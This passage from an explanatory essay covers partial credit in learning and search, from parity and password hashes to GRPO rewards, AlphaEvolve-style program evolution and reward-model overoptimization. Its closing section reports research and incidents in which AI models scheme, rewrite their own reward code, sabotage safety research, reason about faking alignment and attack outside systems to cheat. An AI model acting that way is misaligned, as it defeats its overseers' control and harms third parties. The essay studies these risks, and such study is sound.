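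*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves a much better guarantee for learning the parity of all the input bits with written steps than without them. There is no hidden subset of bits to find in this problem, so the difficulty lies in the calculation. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) shows that predicting the final output of some simple step-by-step processes is at least as hard as learning parity from labels that are sometimes wrong. Gaussian elimination fails on such labels, and computer scientists believe that no other method is fast, so this obstacle is probably not specific to gradient descent.

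But whoever writes out the intermediate products for Kim and Suzuki's model must already know which bits are hidden, so the training signal includes the answer, as with the weasel phrase. Worked steps are therefore a good way to teach a model something that people can already do, but they don't explain how a model could discover a solution that nobody can break into steps.

Sometimes the distribution of the inputs gives gradient descent partial credit. Parity is hard partly because every bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Suppose instead that each bit is +1 nine times out of ten, and that the label is the product of three hidden bits. When the first hidden bit is +1, the label is +1 with probability 82%, because the other two usually agree. When it is −1, the probability is 18%. Each hidden bit is now correlated with the label by itself, while the irrelevant bits are still uncorrelated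 with it.

Groups of related inputs can also help. In experiments reported in *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026), the label was the parity of three hidden variables, and the inputs came in clusters that reflected those variables. Beyond a certain number of inputs, adding more hardly changed how many examples the network needed. Real data contain many uneven frequencies and related features, which is one reason to expect most practical tasks to be easier than parity with evenly balanced bits.

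### Password hashes

Cryptographers design some functions to give no partial credit. A well-run website stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. The hash is a fixed-length string that a public procedure computes from the password. A good hash function changes about half of its output bits whenever the password changes by a single character. If a thief steals the hash and guesses eleven of the password's twelve characters correctly, the hash of that guess looks no closer to the stolen one than the hash of a completely wrong guess.

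So the thief can only use single-step selection. Twelve random characters from the 94 on a standard keyboard can form about 5 × 10^23 passwords, so a computer that tests ten billion a second would need about 750,000 years on average to find the right one. If the hash revealed each correct character, as the clicking lock does, 1,128 guesses would always be enough.

Parity gives a learner that follows its score as little guidance as a hashed password does, but Gaussian elimination solves it quickly. Cryptographers know of no comparable shortcut for a well-designed hash, though they have not proved that none exists. People rarely choose passwords at random, so thieves try common words, names and dates first. This makes each guess more likely to succeed, but a wrong guess still reveals nothing about how close it was.

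## Partial credit in reinforcement learning and in program search by language models

A reward for complete success alone gives a learner no guidance until it first succeeds, just as a password hash gives a thief no credit for a nearly correct guess. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, often with such rewards. The model attempts each problem several times, a checker scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score is often 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 for anything else.

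### Learning from a pass-or-fail reward

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, compares a group of attempts at the same problem. Leaving out some rescaling, its update is

new weights = old weights + learning rate × average of ((reward − group's average reward) × gradient of the attempt's log-probability).

If one of 16 attempts succeeds, its gradient is multiplied by 15/16 and each failure's gradient by −1/16, so the update makes the successful answer more likely. If all 16 fail, every factor is zero and the weights don't change.

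Unlike the loss in pretraining, a pass-or-fail reward hardly changes when a model improves from a very low starting point. If a model's chance of solving a problem rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, its average reward rises by only 0.001, and the algorithm can't detect that rise unless it samples a success.

Suppose a task has ten stages and the model passes each of them 10% of the time. It then needs about 10^10 attempts if only the end earns a reward, and about 100 if each stage earns one and the model keeps what it has learned, as with the silent and the clicking lock. In practice it needs more than 100, because a single success makes a behaviour only somewhat more likely, whereas the thief's dial stays where it was set.

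Partial credit does not have to teach the whole task, however. If it raises the chance of passing each stage from 10% to 50%, the chance of passing all ten rises from one in 10 billion to one in 1,024. A training step with several hundred attempts then has a fair chance of including a success, and training can continue on the pass-or-fail reward alone.

### Problems that a model had never solved

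Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities a model already has. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this claim with DELTA, a collection of programming problems grouped into families. One group of families comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions in its training data.

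Their main experiment used a family in which the factory must accept every robot whose tape contains a given pattern of colours. It had 742 training problems and 100 test problems. The model, Qwen3-4B, has four billion weights, and it solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each. Every training step used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts. The researchers tried three kinds of reward:

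- With a reward only for passing every test case, training made no progress.
- With a reward equal to the share of test cases passed, the score rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps. Fewer than 0.01% of the programs passed every test.
- With the share of test cases first and the pass-or-fail reward afterwards, complete solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps. Then the success rate shot up, and the trained model solved practically all the test problems.

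The model may have been improving gradually during the long flat stretch, rather than finding the answer by luck. If 0.01% of attempts succeeded at the start, a success would occur about once every 13 steps, and each one would make the next slightly more likely. This progress would be invisible for a long time, as it was in the networks that learned parity.

The result is strong evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond what it could do before. The model's success rate before training could still have been up to about one in 4,000, since that is compatible with no successes in 12,800 attempts. But training with the pass-or-fail reward alone failed, which suggests that the real rate was much lower.

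Sun and colleagues also tried saving successful solutions and adding up to three of them to the model's new attempts when the same problem came up again. This made the jump come earlier but slowed the improvement after it, probably because the old solutions no longer resembled what the model would write.

Training on an easier family of problems can take the place of partial credit, but only some families work. After some basic training, Sun and colleagues gave the model one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty. The model went on to master the target family after training on problems that involved recognising patterns on the tape, but its success rate stayed low after training on problems that involved reading the tape as a number. Similarly, rewarding a simpler logic function in Avida helped only if the instructions for it were also useful for EQU.

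Partial credit did not always work. In a harder family of problems, the share of test cases passed rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution. The model received credit for some improvements, but evidently not for ones that led towards the answer.

### When partial credit replaces the goal

The model that received only partial credit illustrates the drawback of such rewards. A factory that rejects every robot passes every test in which rejection is correct, so it earns a reward without recognising any pattern.

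Partial credit can also favour an approach that never passes every test. Suppose one approach's programs always pass nine tests out of ten, and another's pass all ten half the time and six the other half. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the first averages 0.9 and the second 0.8. A pass-or-fail reward gives them 0 and 0.5, so it makes sense to switch to that reward once successes occur often enough.

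In an early example from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a learner for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. The following year Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that credit for progress leaves the best behaviour unchanged if the learner loses that credit whenever it loses the progress, so that riding a full circle earns nothing. But the learner also loses the credit when the attempt ends, so the rule cannot reward a finished program for passing nine tests out of ten.

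Partial credit can also guide the search for solutions without being the final reward. In *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), the model breaks each problem into smaller goals that a checker can test. The search scores partial solutions by the goals they meet and extends or recombines the promising ones. When the search produces training data, the known correct answers determine which solutions count as successes.

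Xu and colleagues tested this on questions that require combining several facts. GRPO lowered the accuracy of a model with three billion weights from 4.0% to 2.1%. The accuracy of a model with eight billion weights fell from 6.6% to 5.6%, which could be chance. Xu and colleagues report consistent gains with their own method, but it depends on the quality of the smaller goals, which the model writes itself.

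### Evolving programs with a language model

Cumulative selection can also work on a model's output while its weights stay fixed. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, and its successor AlphaEvolve search for computer programs in this way. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that starts from a simple program and a scoring function, both supplied by the user:

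1. Draw a parent program from a database, along with some other earlier programs as inspiration.
2. Put them into a prompt, usually with their scores.
3. Have a language model propose changes to the parent.
4. Run the changed program and score the result.
5. Store the new program with its score and return to step 1.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes program search by a language model as a loop that "mimics natural selection", in which the model proposes mutations and a scorer measures their fitness. The mutations are far from blind, because the model has learned from a great deal of existing code and mathematics. FunSearch needed millions of samples from small models to evolve a single function of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models and can evolve hundreds of lines with thousands of samples.

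AlphaEvolve also accumulates gains in a second way. On many mathematical problems, it evolves search programs, each of which has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution that earlier programs found. The programs selected early tend to be good at making large gains from a poor start, and later ones at making fine adjustments. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

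Novikov and colleagues tested how much evolution contributed by comparing their full system with a version that gave the language model the same initial program every time. They ran both on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which involves finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one. The version without evolution did significantly worse on both, averaged over three runs. But that version lacks both retention and selection, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

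*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same type and shows that the details of the loop can matter too. In packing 26 circles into a square, a plain evolutionary loop needed more than twice as many evaluations as the full system to reach the same result.

### Evolved answers against independent draws

Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025) built Mind Evolution, described in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, which evolves written answers instead of programs. A language model revises and combines earlier answers, and a checker scores each one and lists its faults. The researchers compared Mind Evolution with best-of-N, which draws independent answers until one succeeds, and limited both to 800 answers per problem. A third method wrote ten drafts and revised each separately for 80 rounds, so it retained earlier work but never selected among the drafts.

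Three of the tasks involved planning trips or meetings under many constraints. The fourth, StegPoet, required hiding a message in a poem, story or essay. The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the table gives the share of problems it solved:

| Task | One attempt | Best-of-N | Ten drafts, revised separately | Mind Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 5.6% | 55.6% | 82.8% | 95.6% |
| Trip Planning | 20.6% | 77.2% | 74.4% | 96.2% |
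| Meeting Planning | 20.8% | 69.4% | 62.0% | 85.0% |
| StegPoet | 0% | 1.0% | 19.8% | 46.5% |

Best-of-N showed the limit of single-step selection. If every TravelPlanner problem had a 5.6% chance of success per attempt, 800 attempts would solve practically all of them. But 80 of the 180 problems remained unsolved, so the chance on most of these must have been well below 1%. Mind Evolution solved many of them with fewer answers, averaging 174 model calls per problem against 472 for Best-of-N.

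Revising drafts without selecting among them did worse than independent draws on two of the four tasks. Retaining earlier work is evidently not enough if the search continues from a poor draft.

Much of Mind Evolution's advantage comes from information that best-of-N does not receive. TravelPlanner has unstated rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice, which a model can learn only from the checker's comments. Lee and colleagues removed four components of Mind Evolution, including these comments and a step in which the model criticises earlier answers. The stripped version still kept and selected answers by score, which gave the model a better starting point but no indication of what to change. It solved only 46.1% of the TravelPlanner problems, fewer than best-of-N. Adding the criticism step raised this to 71.1%, and adding the comments raised it from 76.1% to 91.1%.

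Partial progress can also be kept within a single program. Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025), in *Language Modeling by Language Models*, used language models to invent designs for small language models. Their system, Genesys, keeps an evolutionary tree of designs and builds each new one unit by unit. If a unit fails its check, Genesys goes back to the last working state and tries again. This raised the share of valid designs by about 86 percentage points compared with asking for the whole program at once.

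A mistake then spoils one unit instead of the whole design, as with Hora's watches. Cheng and colleagues also ran a version that chose parent designs at random. They concluded from their ablations as a whole that the full system makes discovery more stable and measurably improves fitness over time.

### Comparisons with small or no gains

In *EvoFlux*, Bhandari, Yue and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller advantage in one test. EvoFlux helps small language models plan sequences of calls to outside tools. It runs each plan, makes limited changes such as swapping a tool or correcting a parameter, and keeps a pool of plans that another model scores. With 18 candidates per task, EvoFlux averaged 3.94 out of 10, against 3.91 for the best of 18 random picks. With a weaker model and 14 candidates, the scores were 2.45 and 2.39.

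These figures are weak evidence about independent sampling, because the random picks came from EvoFlux's own pool and so benefited from its evolution. The pool also seems to have held only about as many plans as the baseline drew, in which case the two scores could hardly differ. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that a true best-of-N test would need fresh plans.

The comparison with simple retrying is more useful. Models that could try up to ten times, seeing the error message after each failure, scored between 0.62 and 1.55. Evolution added between 0.79 and 2.38 points, though the full system used three to eight times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). Some of the gain may be luck, because the system reports the highest of many noisy scores.

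For three of the four models, random changes produced plans about as good as changes the model proposed after seeing the errors. Only the strongest model's proposals were clearly better than random changes. So for the weaker models, most of the benefit came from limiting changes to sensible types and selecting among the results.

The most serious challenge to elaborate evolutionary systems comes from *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), which compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Independent sampling asks a language model for many programs and keeps the best. Sequential conditioned sampling shows the model some earlier programs that ran without errors, chosen at random regardless of their scores. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem,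 and all used Gemini 2.5 models and the same basic instructions.

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Sequential sampling beat independent sampling on four problems, lost on two and tied on three, so seeing earlier programs helped a little even without selection by score. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the expense, so any single result is uncertain.

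Even when programs are sampled independently, the search is partly cumulative, because many of the programs search for good numbers themselves, for example by adjusting the positions of circles until the packing stops improving. The outer loop then only has to find a suitable method, which a capable language model may propose in a few tries.

This would explain why the formulation of the problem mattered more than the method. On one problem, a bound from Fourier analysis where lower is better, all three methods reached 0.3521 with the original formulation and 0.3482 after Gideoni and colleagues reformulated it to allow a wider class of functions.

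The kissing number problem in 11 dimensions is the clearest exception. Both simple methods found 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found 402, while AlphaEvolve, probably with a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, reached 593, beating the previous record of 592. Gideoni and colleagues expected iterative methods to do better here because, they note, language models tend to build such arrangements from scratch in their first answer instead of extending known ones.

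### When retention pays

When partial credit and heritable variation are available, keeping partial progress helps if a single draw is very unlikely to succeed. In ten machine learning competitions, where a first attempt leaves much to improve, Gideoni and colleagues found that sequential sampling matched or beat a specialised evolutionary system in six, while independent sampling did so in only two. In ten difficult scheduling and routing-type problems with only 50 programs each, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. One explanation Gideoni and colleagues offer is that a strictly sequential search can get stuck on a poor path, as a population can get stuck on a low fitness peak.

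Showing the model earlier programs also makes each request longer and more expensive, and it forces each round to wait for the one before. On the mathematical problems, the two simple methods took one to three hours, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

In *ELMER*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2027) show how much a search depends on its mutations. They evolved programs to trade in financial markets and measured each by its Sharpe ratio, the return relative to its variability. They ran 36 searches with each source of mutations, using the same selection methods for every source and 1,000 evaluations per search.

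| Source of mutations | Average score on data used for selection | Average score on later data |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained language model | −0.18 | −0.22 |
| Handwritten random changes to the code | 1.19 | 0.35 |
| Language model trained on examples of changes | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| Language model also trained to control the size of changes | 1.44 | 0.45 |

With the untrained model, the selected programs were not profitable on average, even on the data used to select them. Small changes in code can alter nearly everything a trading program does, so a child program may inherit little of its parent's success. Siper and colleagues found that changing a program's written description preserved more of the parent's score than changing its code, when both changes altered the program's behaviour by the same small or moderate amount.

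A search can also stop improving because the model stops producing useful new ideas. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) reports an evolutionary search for a better way to predict molecular properties. Using only the model's own knowledge, the search found its best program in the first generation, which raised the score from 0.791 to 0.797. When the system also searched the research literature, the score kept improving until the fifth generation and reached 0.815.

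Finally, when scores are noisy, a search tends to keep candidates that scored well by luck. If 50 equally good candidates each get a score with a typical error of five points, the top scorer will look about 11 points better than it is. Gideoni and colleagues found this problem in searches for agent scaffolds, which are programs that organise several calls to a language model to answer a question. Researchers usually score scaffolds on only about 100 questions. On competition mathematics, the scaffolds selected by automated searches lost more than ten points on new questions. A simple majority vote over several answers lost only about five and scored higher than any of those scaffolds. Independent sampling found a better scaffold once the researchers retested the most promising candidates on more questions before choosing one.

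## What retained progress implies for arguments about AI risk

Training and the searches for agent scaffolds always select on a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what people want. Several arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous concern what happens when a search that keeps its gains selects on a proxy for a long time.

### Scores that fail far from the starting point

In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune evolved images, scoring each by how confident a trained classifier was that it showed a particular thing, such as a digit or a school bus. After 200 generations, the median confidence for digits was 99.99%, but to people the images looked like static or abstract patterns. With a classifier that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, images made of regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88% after 5,000 generations.

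The classifiers worked well on ordinary pictures, where the features they relied on nearly always come with the object. Selection produced images that had the features without the object. Nguyen and his colleagues then retrained the classifiers with the evolved images as an extra category and evolved new images against them. The new images fooled the retrained digit classifier as easily as before, but the photograph classifier's median confidence in them fell to about 12%.

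Language models have a similar problem. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model optimizes against this kind of proxy. Because human judgments are expensive, they used the scores of a reward model with six billion weights instead and treated them as correct. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices and used those as the proxies.

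They compared best-of-n, which here keeps the answer with the highest proxy score out of n, with reinforcement learning, which is cumulative. To compare how far the two methods move a model, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's distribution of answers differs from the original. For best-of-n it is

log n − (n − 1)/n,

or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000, the most they tried. A divergence of 20 would take about 1.3 billion answers. In reinforcement learning, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

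If d is the square root of the divergence, the true score changed approximately as follows:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd);
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. With both methods, the true score rises to a peak and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. By these formulas, the true score falls back to the original model's level at four times the divergence at which it peaked for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

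However, cumulative optimization was not worse in every respect. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the model and to degrade it. At equal proxy scores, the two methods performed similarly, and reinforcement learning peaked at a higher true score. The danger is that reinforcement learning can easily continue past its peak, whereas best-of-n soon needs too many answers to go much further.

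Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, for example, the model may keep scoring longer answers higher even when they are already far too long. Random error in the proxy does not explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the two have equal variance, half of any apparent gain is real, so the true score still rises, only more slowly.

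Developers can stop early or collect fresh comparisons as the model changes. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, retraining the reward model k times along the way adds βd log k to the final true score, though this assumes α and β stay the same.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Another language model, GPT-4, judged the results.

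More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far optimization should go for a given amount of preference data. They prove that the true gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the data limit is roughly what one would get by drawing 2pM answers and keeping the truly best one. Beyond a divergence of about log(pM), further optimization has nothing more to learn from the data. More data raises the ceiling slowly. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by 38%.

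The proof assumes that each answer's quality is independent of every other answer's, like fitness in the House of Cards model, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalize from one answer to another, but the formula still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-weight model as the judge. These experiments used best-of-n and a method that reweights the starting model's answers, so they do not test long runs of reinforcement learning.

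A survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, describes a harmless example of an over-optimized proxy (Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). OpenAI built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained models mentioned them more often, OpenAI used their outputs to train new models, and several versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins excessively.

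### Counting the systems that would score well

Anyone who can check the true score can see over-optimization. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) considers a failure that might not be visible during training at all, in which an AI performs well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith calls such an AI a schemer, and put the chance that standard methods would produce one at about 25%, if the AI was goal-directed and understood that it was in training.

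One reason to expect scheming is a counting argument. Suppose training rewards an AI for collecting gold coins during each task. An AI that collects them because it wants to must have that goal, or another that nearly always coincides with it. But an AI with almost any long-term goal might also collect the coins, if it expected good behaviour to protect its goal and let it pursue that goal later. There are many more goals of the second kind, so unless something favours the first kind, training will probably produce a schemer.

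*Counting arguments in AI safety* gives a cruder version: humans would survive under only a tiny fraction of possible goals, so a superintelligent AI will probably have a goal outside that fraction. Stated this broadly, the argument has the same fault as Hoyle's junkyard argument. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares such reasoning to creationist calculations about proteins, and Carlsmith agrees that the same reasoning would "prove" that nobody can build a car, since most arrangements of car parts are not cars.

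Carlsmith's own version is harder to dismiss, because it counts only AIs that already score well. Selection cannot favor one candidate over another with the same score, so the number of candidates of each kind can affect which kind results. For example, simulated populations drifting among RNA sequences seldom find the shapes that few sequences produce.

Carlsmith nevertheless doubts that the count translates directly into a probability. If schemers' goals outnumbered the others by 2^100 to one, and each step of gradient descent could halve the remaining possibilities, 100 extra steps would offset the difference, and large training runs may have more than a million steps. But those steps would help only if schemers scored worse or training had some other bias against them. Carlsmith thinks schemers might well score worse, because they have to spend effort working out when to behave. Carlsmith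 therefore relies on a "hazy" version of the argument, in which the many ways to become a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously but do not determine its probability.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), on their AI Optimists blog, with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. A network that learns the right pattern must behave in a particular way on new examples, while one that only memorizes its training data can do anything on them. There are therefore far more ways to memorize than to learn the pattern, so by this argument training should produce networks that fail on new examples.

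One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. Of all the functions that get the 992 problems right, only about one in 10^185,000,000 gets more than half of the others right, yet the trained network generalized. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training examples and fail on others. These networks had weights close to those of good networks, but ordinary training avoided them.

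Belrose and Pope conclude that we should not treat all possibilities as equally likely just because we have no reason to prefer one. They reject the hazy version of the counting argument for the same reason. They also doubt that an AI's goal is stored separately from its abilities, so that training could swap the goal and leave the abilities intact. In their view, a goal is a summary of how a system behaves, and counting goals is as arbitrary as counting functions.

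The experiments on randomly sampled networks support part of this reply. If every function that fits the training images were equally likely, a network sorting ten kinds of handwritten digit would get about 10% of new images right. The typical network that Pakman and colleagues found among those that fit did far better, so counting the weight settings that fit gives a very different answer from counting the functions that fit, even without the bias that gradient descent adds.

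The same experiments show how a better counting argument might work. As the training set grew, the networks that fit it became more alike in their accuracy, and gradient descent's advantage over a typical one of these networks generally shrank. If these trends continued at much larger scales, the share of well-scoring weights that produce schemers would be a reasonable guide to what training produces. This is the volume hypothesis applied to motives instead of accuracy. Those who expect schemers would have to show that schemers take up a large share of the well-scoring weights, or that training is biased toward them, and nobody has measured either.

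Critics of the counting argument for scheming have to show more than good performance on new examples. Pakman and colleagues drew their test images from the same source as their training images, and a schemer would pass that kind of test because it would misbehave only when it saw a real opportunity. Belrose and Pope offer some reasons to expect training to disfavour schemers. For example, networks tend to learn functions that change gradually with their inputs, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. That is plausible, but it extrapolates from much simpler behaviour. The parallel with memorization shows that a large number of possible schemers is not enough to predict that training will produce one, but it does not show that schemers are unlikely.

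### Small acts of gaming as steps to larger ones

Training could also produce bad behaviour through a series of smaller steps, each with its own reward. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the developers did not intend. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic built a series of training tasks in which the reward hacking became gradually more serious, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave the model access to the code that calculated its reward, without training it on that task. It rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, while a model that had not gone through the series never did so in 100,000 attempts.

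At a rate of one in 728, the first model would show the behaviour about once per training step if it made the 768 attempts per step that Sun and colleagues used on their programming puzzles. The other model's result, none in 100,000, is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in 100,000, or at most one case every 43 steps. If a later task rewarded the behaviour, training would have cases to reinforce much sooner in the first model. The earlier tasks would then have served the same purpose as the simpler logic functions in Avida.

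In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a study in which they told a model about some ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its instructions or in synthetic documents. They then trained it in real training environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. Once the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that training had never rewarded. It tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project in 12% of attempts, and when the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about pretending to be aligned. Later training on human feedback made it behave well in ordinary conversations but not in more complex tasks.

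The study suggests a different mechanism from Avida's, because the cheating was not a component of the sabotage. The model had probably learned from human writing that cheating goes with other bad behaviour, so that rewarding cheating strengthened the rest. When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

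Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models of 7 to 120 billion weights. Most runs learned to cheat, but the wider effects were uneven. For the runs they list, the rates of misbehaviour on unrelated tests were:

| How the model learned about the cheats | Average over all tests | Highest rate on any one test |
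|---|---|---|
| From its instructions, which told it not to use them | 4.0–6.4% | 18–27% |
| From synthetic documents | 5.7–12.8% | 15–65% |
| From both | 2.3–14.8% | 14–71% |

Rates of misbehaviour were highest in a test of whether the model would frame a colleague. The synthetic documents alone made two of the four models worse, so some of the misbehaviour did not come from cheating. For one of the worst models, a comparison model trained without opportunities to cheat also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour.

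Anthropic researchers found much more serious effects at a larger scale. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models in 80 real environments that the researchers knew were open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the resulting model attacked outside companies' systems to steal an answer key, even after describing the systems as real. The model before this training never made an unauthorized attack.

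The model pursued the reward for the task at hand, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or influence later training, so it was not a schemer in Carlsmith's sense. It seemed well behaved wherever there was no obvious grader, so ordinary tests would hardly have revealed the problem. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that several of its frontier models also reasoned explicitly about what their grader would reward at some points in training.

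Similar behaviour has occurred outside planned experiments. Rogero describes how OpenAI models exploited an internal software system for over two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. After OpenAI revoked that access and continued training, the models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on a task. These events are consistent with gradual escalation, but they do not show that rewarding each step led to the next. Qi and colleagues call reward hacking in training a plausible risk factor for such incidents.

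### Behaviour that training never rewards

The main reply to these arguments is that training cannot reinforce an action that the model never takes, or build towards one through steps that bring no reward. Some of Golechha and colleagues' results fit this. The two OpenAI models they tested, with 20 and 120 billion weights, never learned to cheat from the documents alone, but both did when the instructions also described the cheats. The other two models learned to cheat from the documents, but only after the researchers changed the training settings to encourage exploration.

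Carlsmith raises a similar objection to one route by which training might create a schemer. Suppose an AI is curious about whatever helps with its current task. Extending its curiosity slightly further into the future would probably not make it behave better in training, because it would still have no long-term plan that good behaviour would serve. Gradient descent responds to the effects of tiny changes, so it might never find the larger change that would improve the AI's behaviour. Carlsmith compares this to trying to turn a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the distant future by slightly adjusting the connections in his brain.

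Carlsmith considers this a fairly strong objection but not a decisive one. People used to think eyes could not evolve gradually, and a network with billions of weights may offer paths nobody has thought of. The objection also does not apply if a long-term goal arises as a side effect of learning something else. Once such a goal led an AI to behave well in training, training would reinforce whatever produced the good behaviour, including the goal. Developers could try to prevent this early on, for example by penalizing an AI that gives up coins now for more coins later, but this would work less well once the AI understood why it was being offered the trade.

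The experiments on reward hacking limit the reply further. MacDiarmid and colleagues never rewarded sabotage, but their model attempted it anyway. A behaviour can therefore appear without being rewarded if training rewards something the model associates with it. Golechha and colleagues got more consistent cheating when they kept only hard problems, which a strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved about 5% of the time. When honest attempts almost never succeed, cheating may be the only way to earn a reward. Giving partial credit for honest progress could help, as long as the credit is not easy to game.

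The size of an unrewarded gap also depends on the model. If a model gets each stage of a harmful ten-stage plan right only 10% of the time, the plan will practically never succeed during training. A model that gets each stage right 90% of the time will complete the plan in about 35% of attempts, even if it has never been rewarded for an individual stage.
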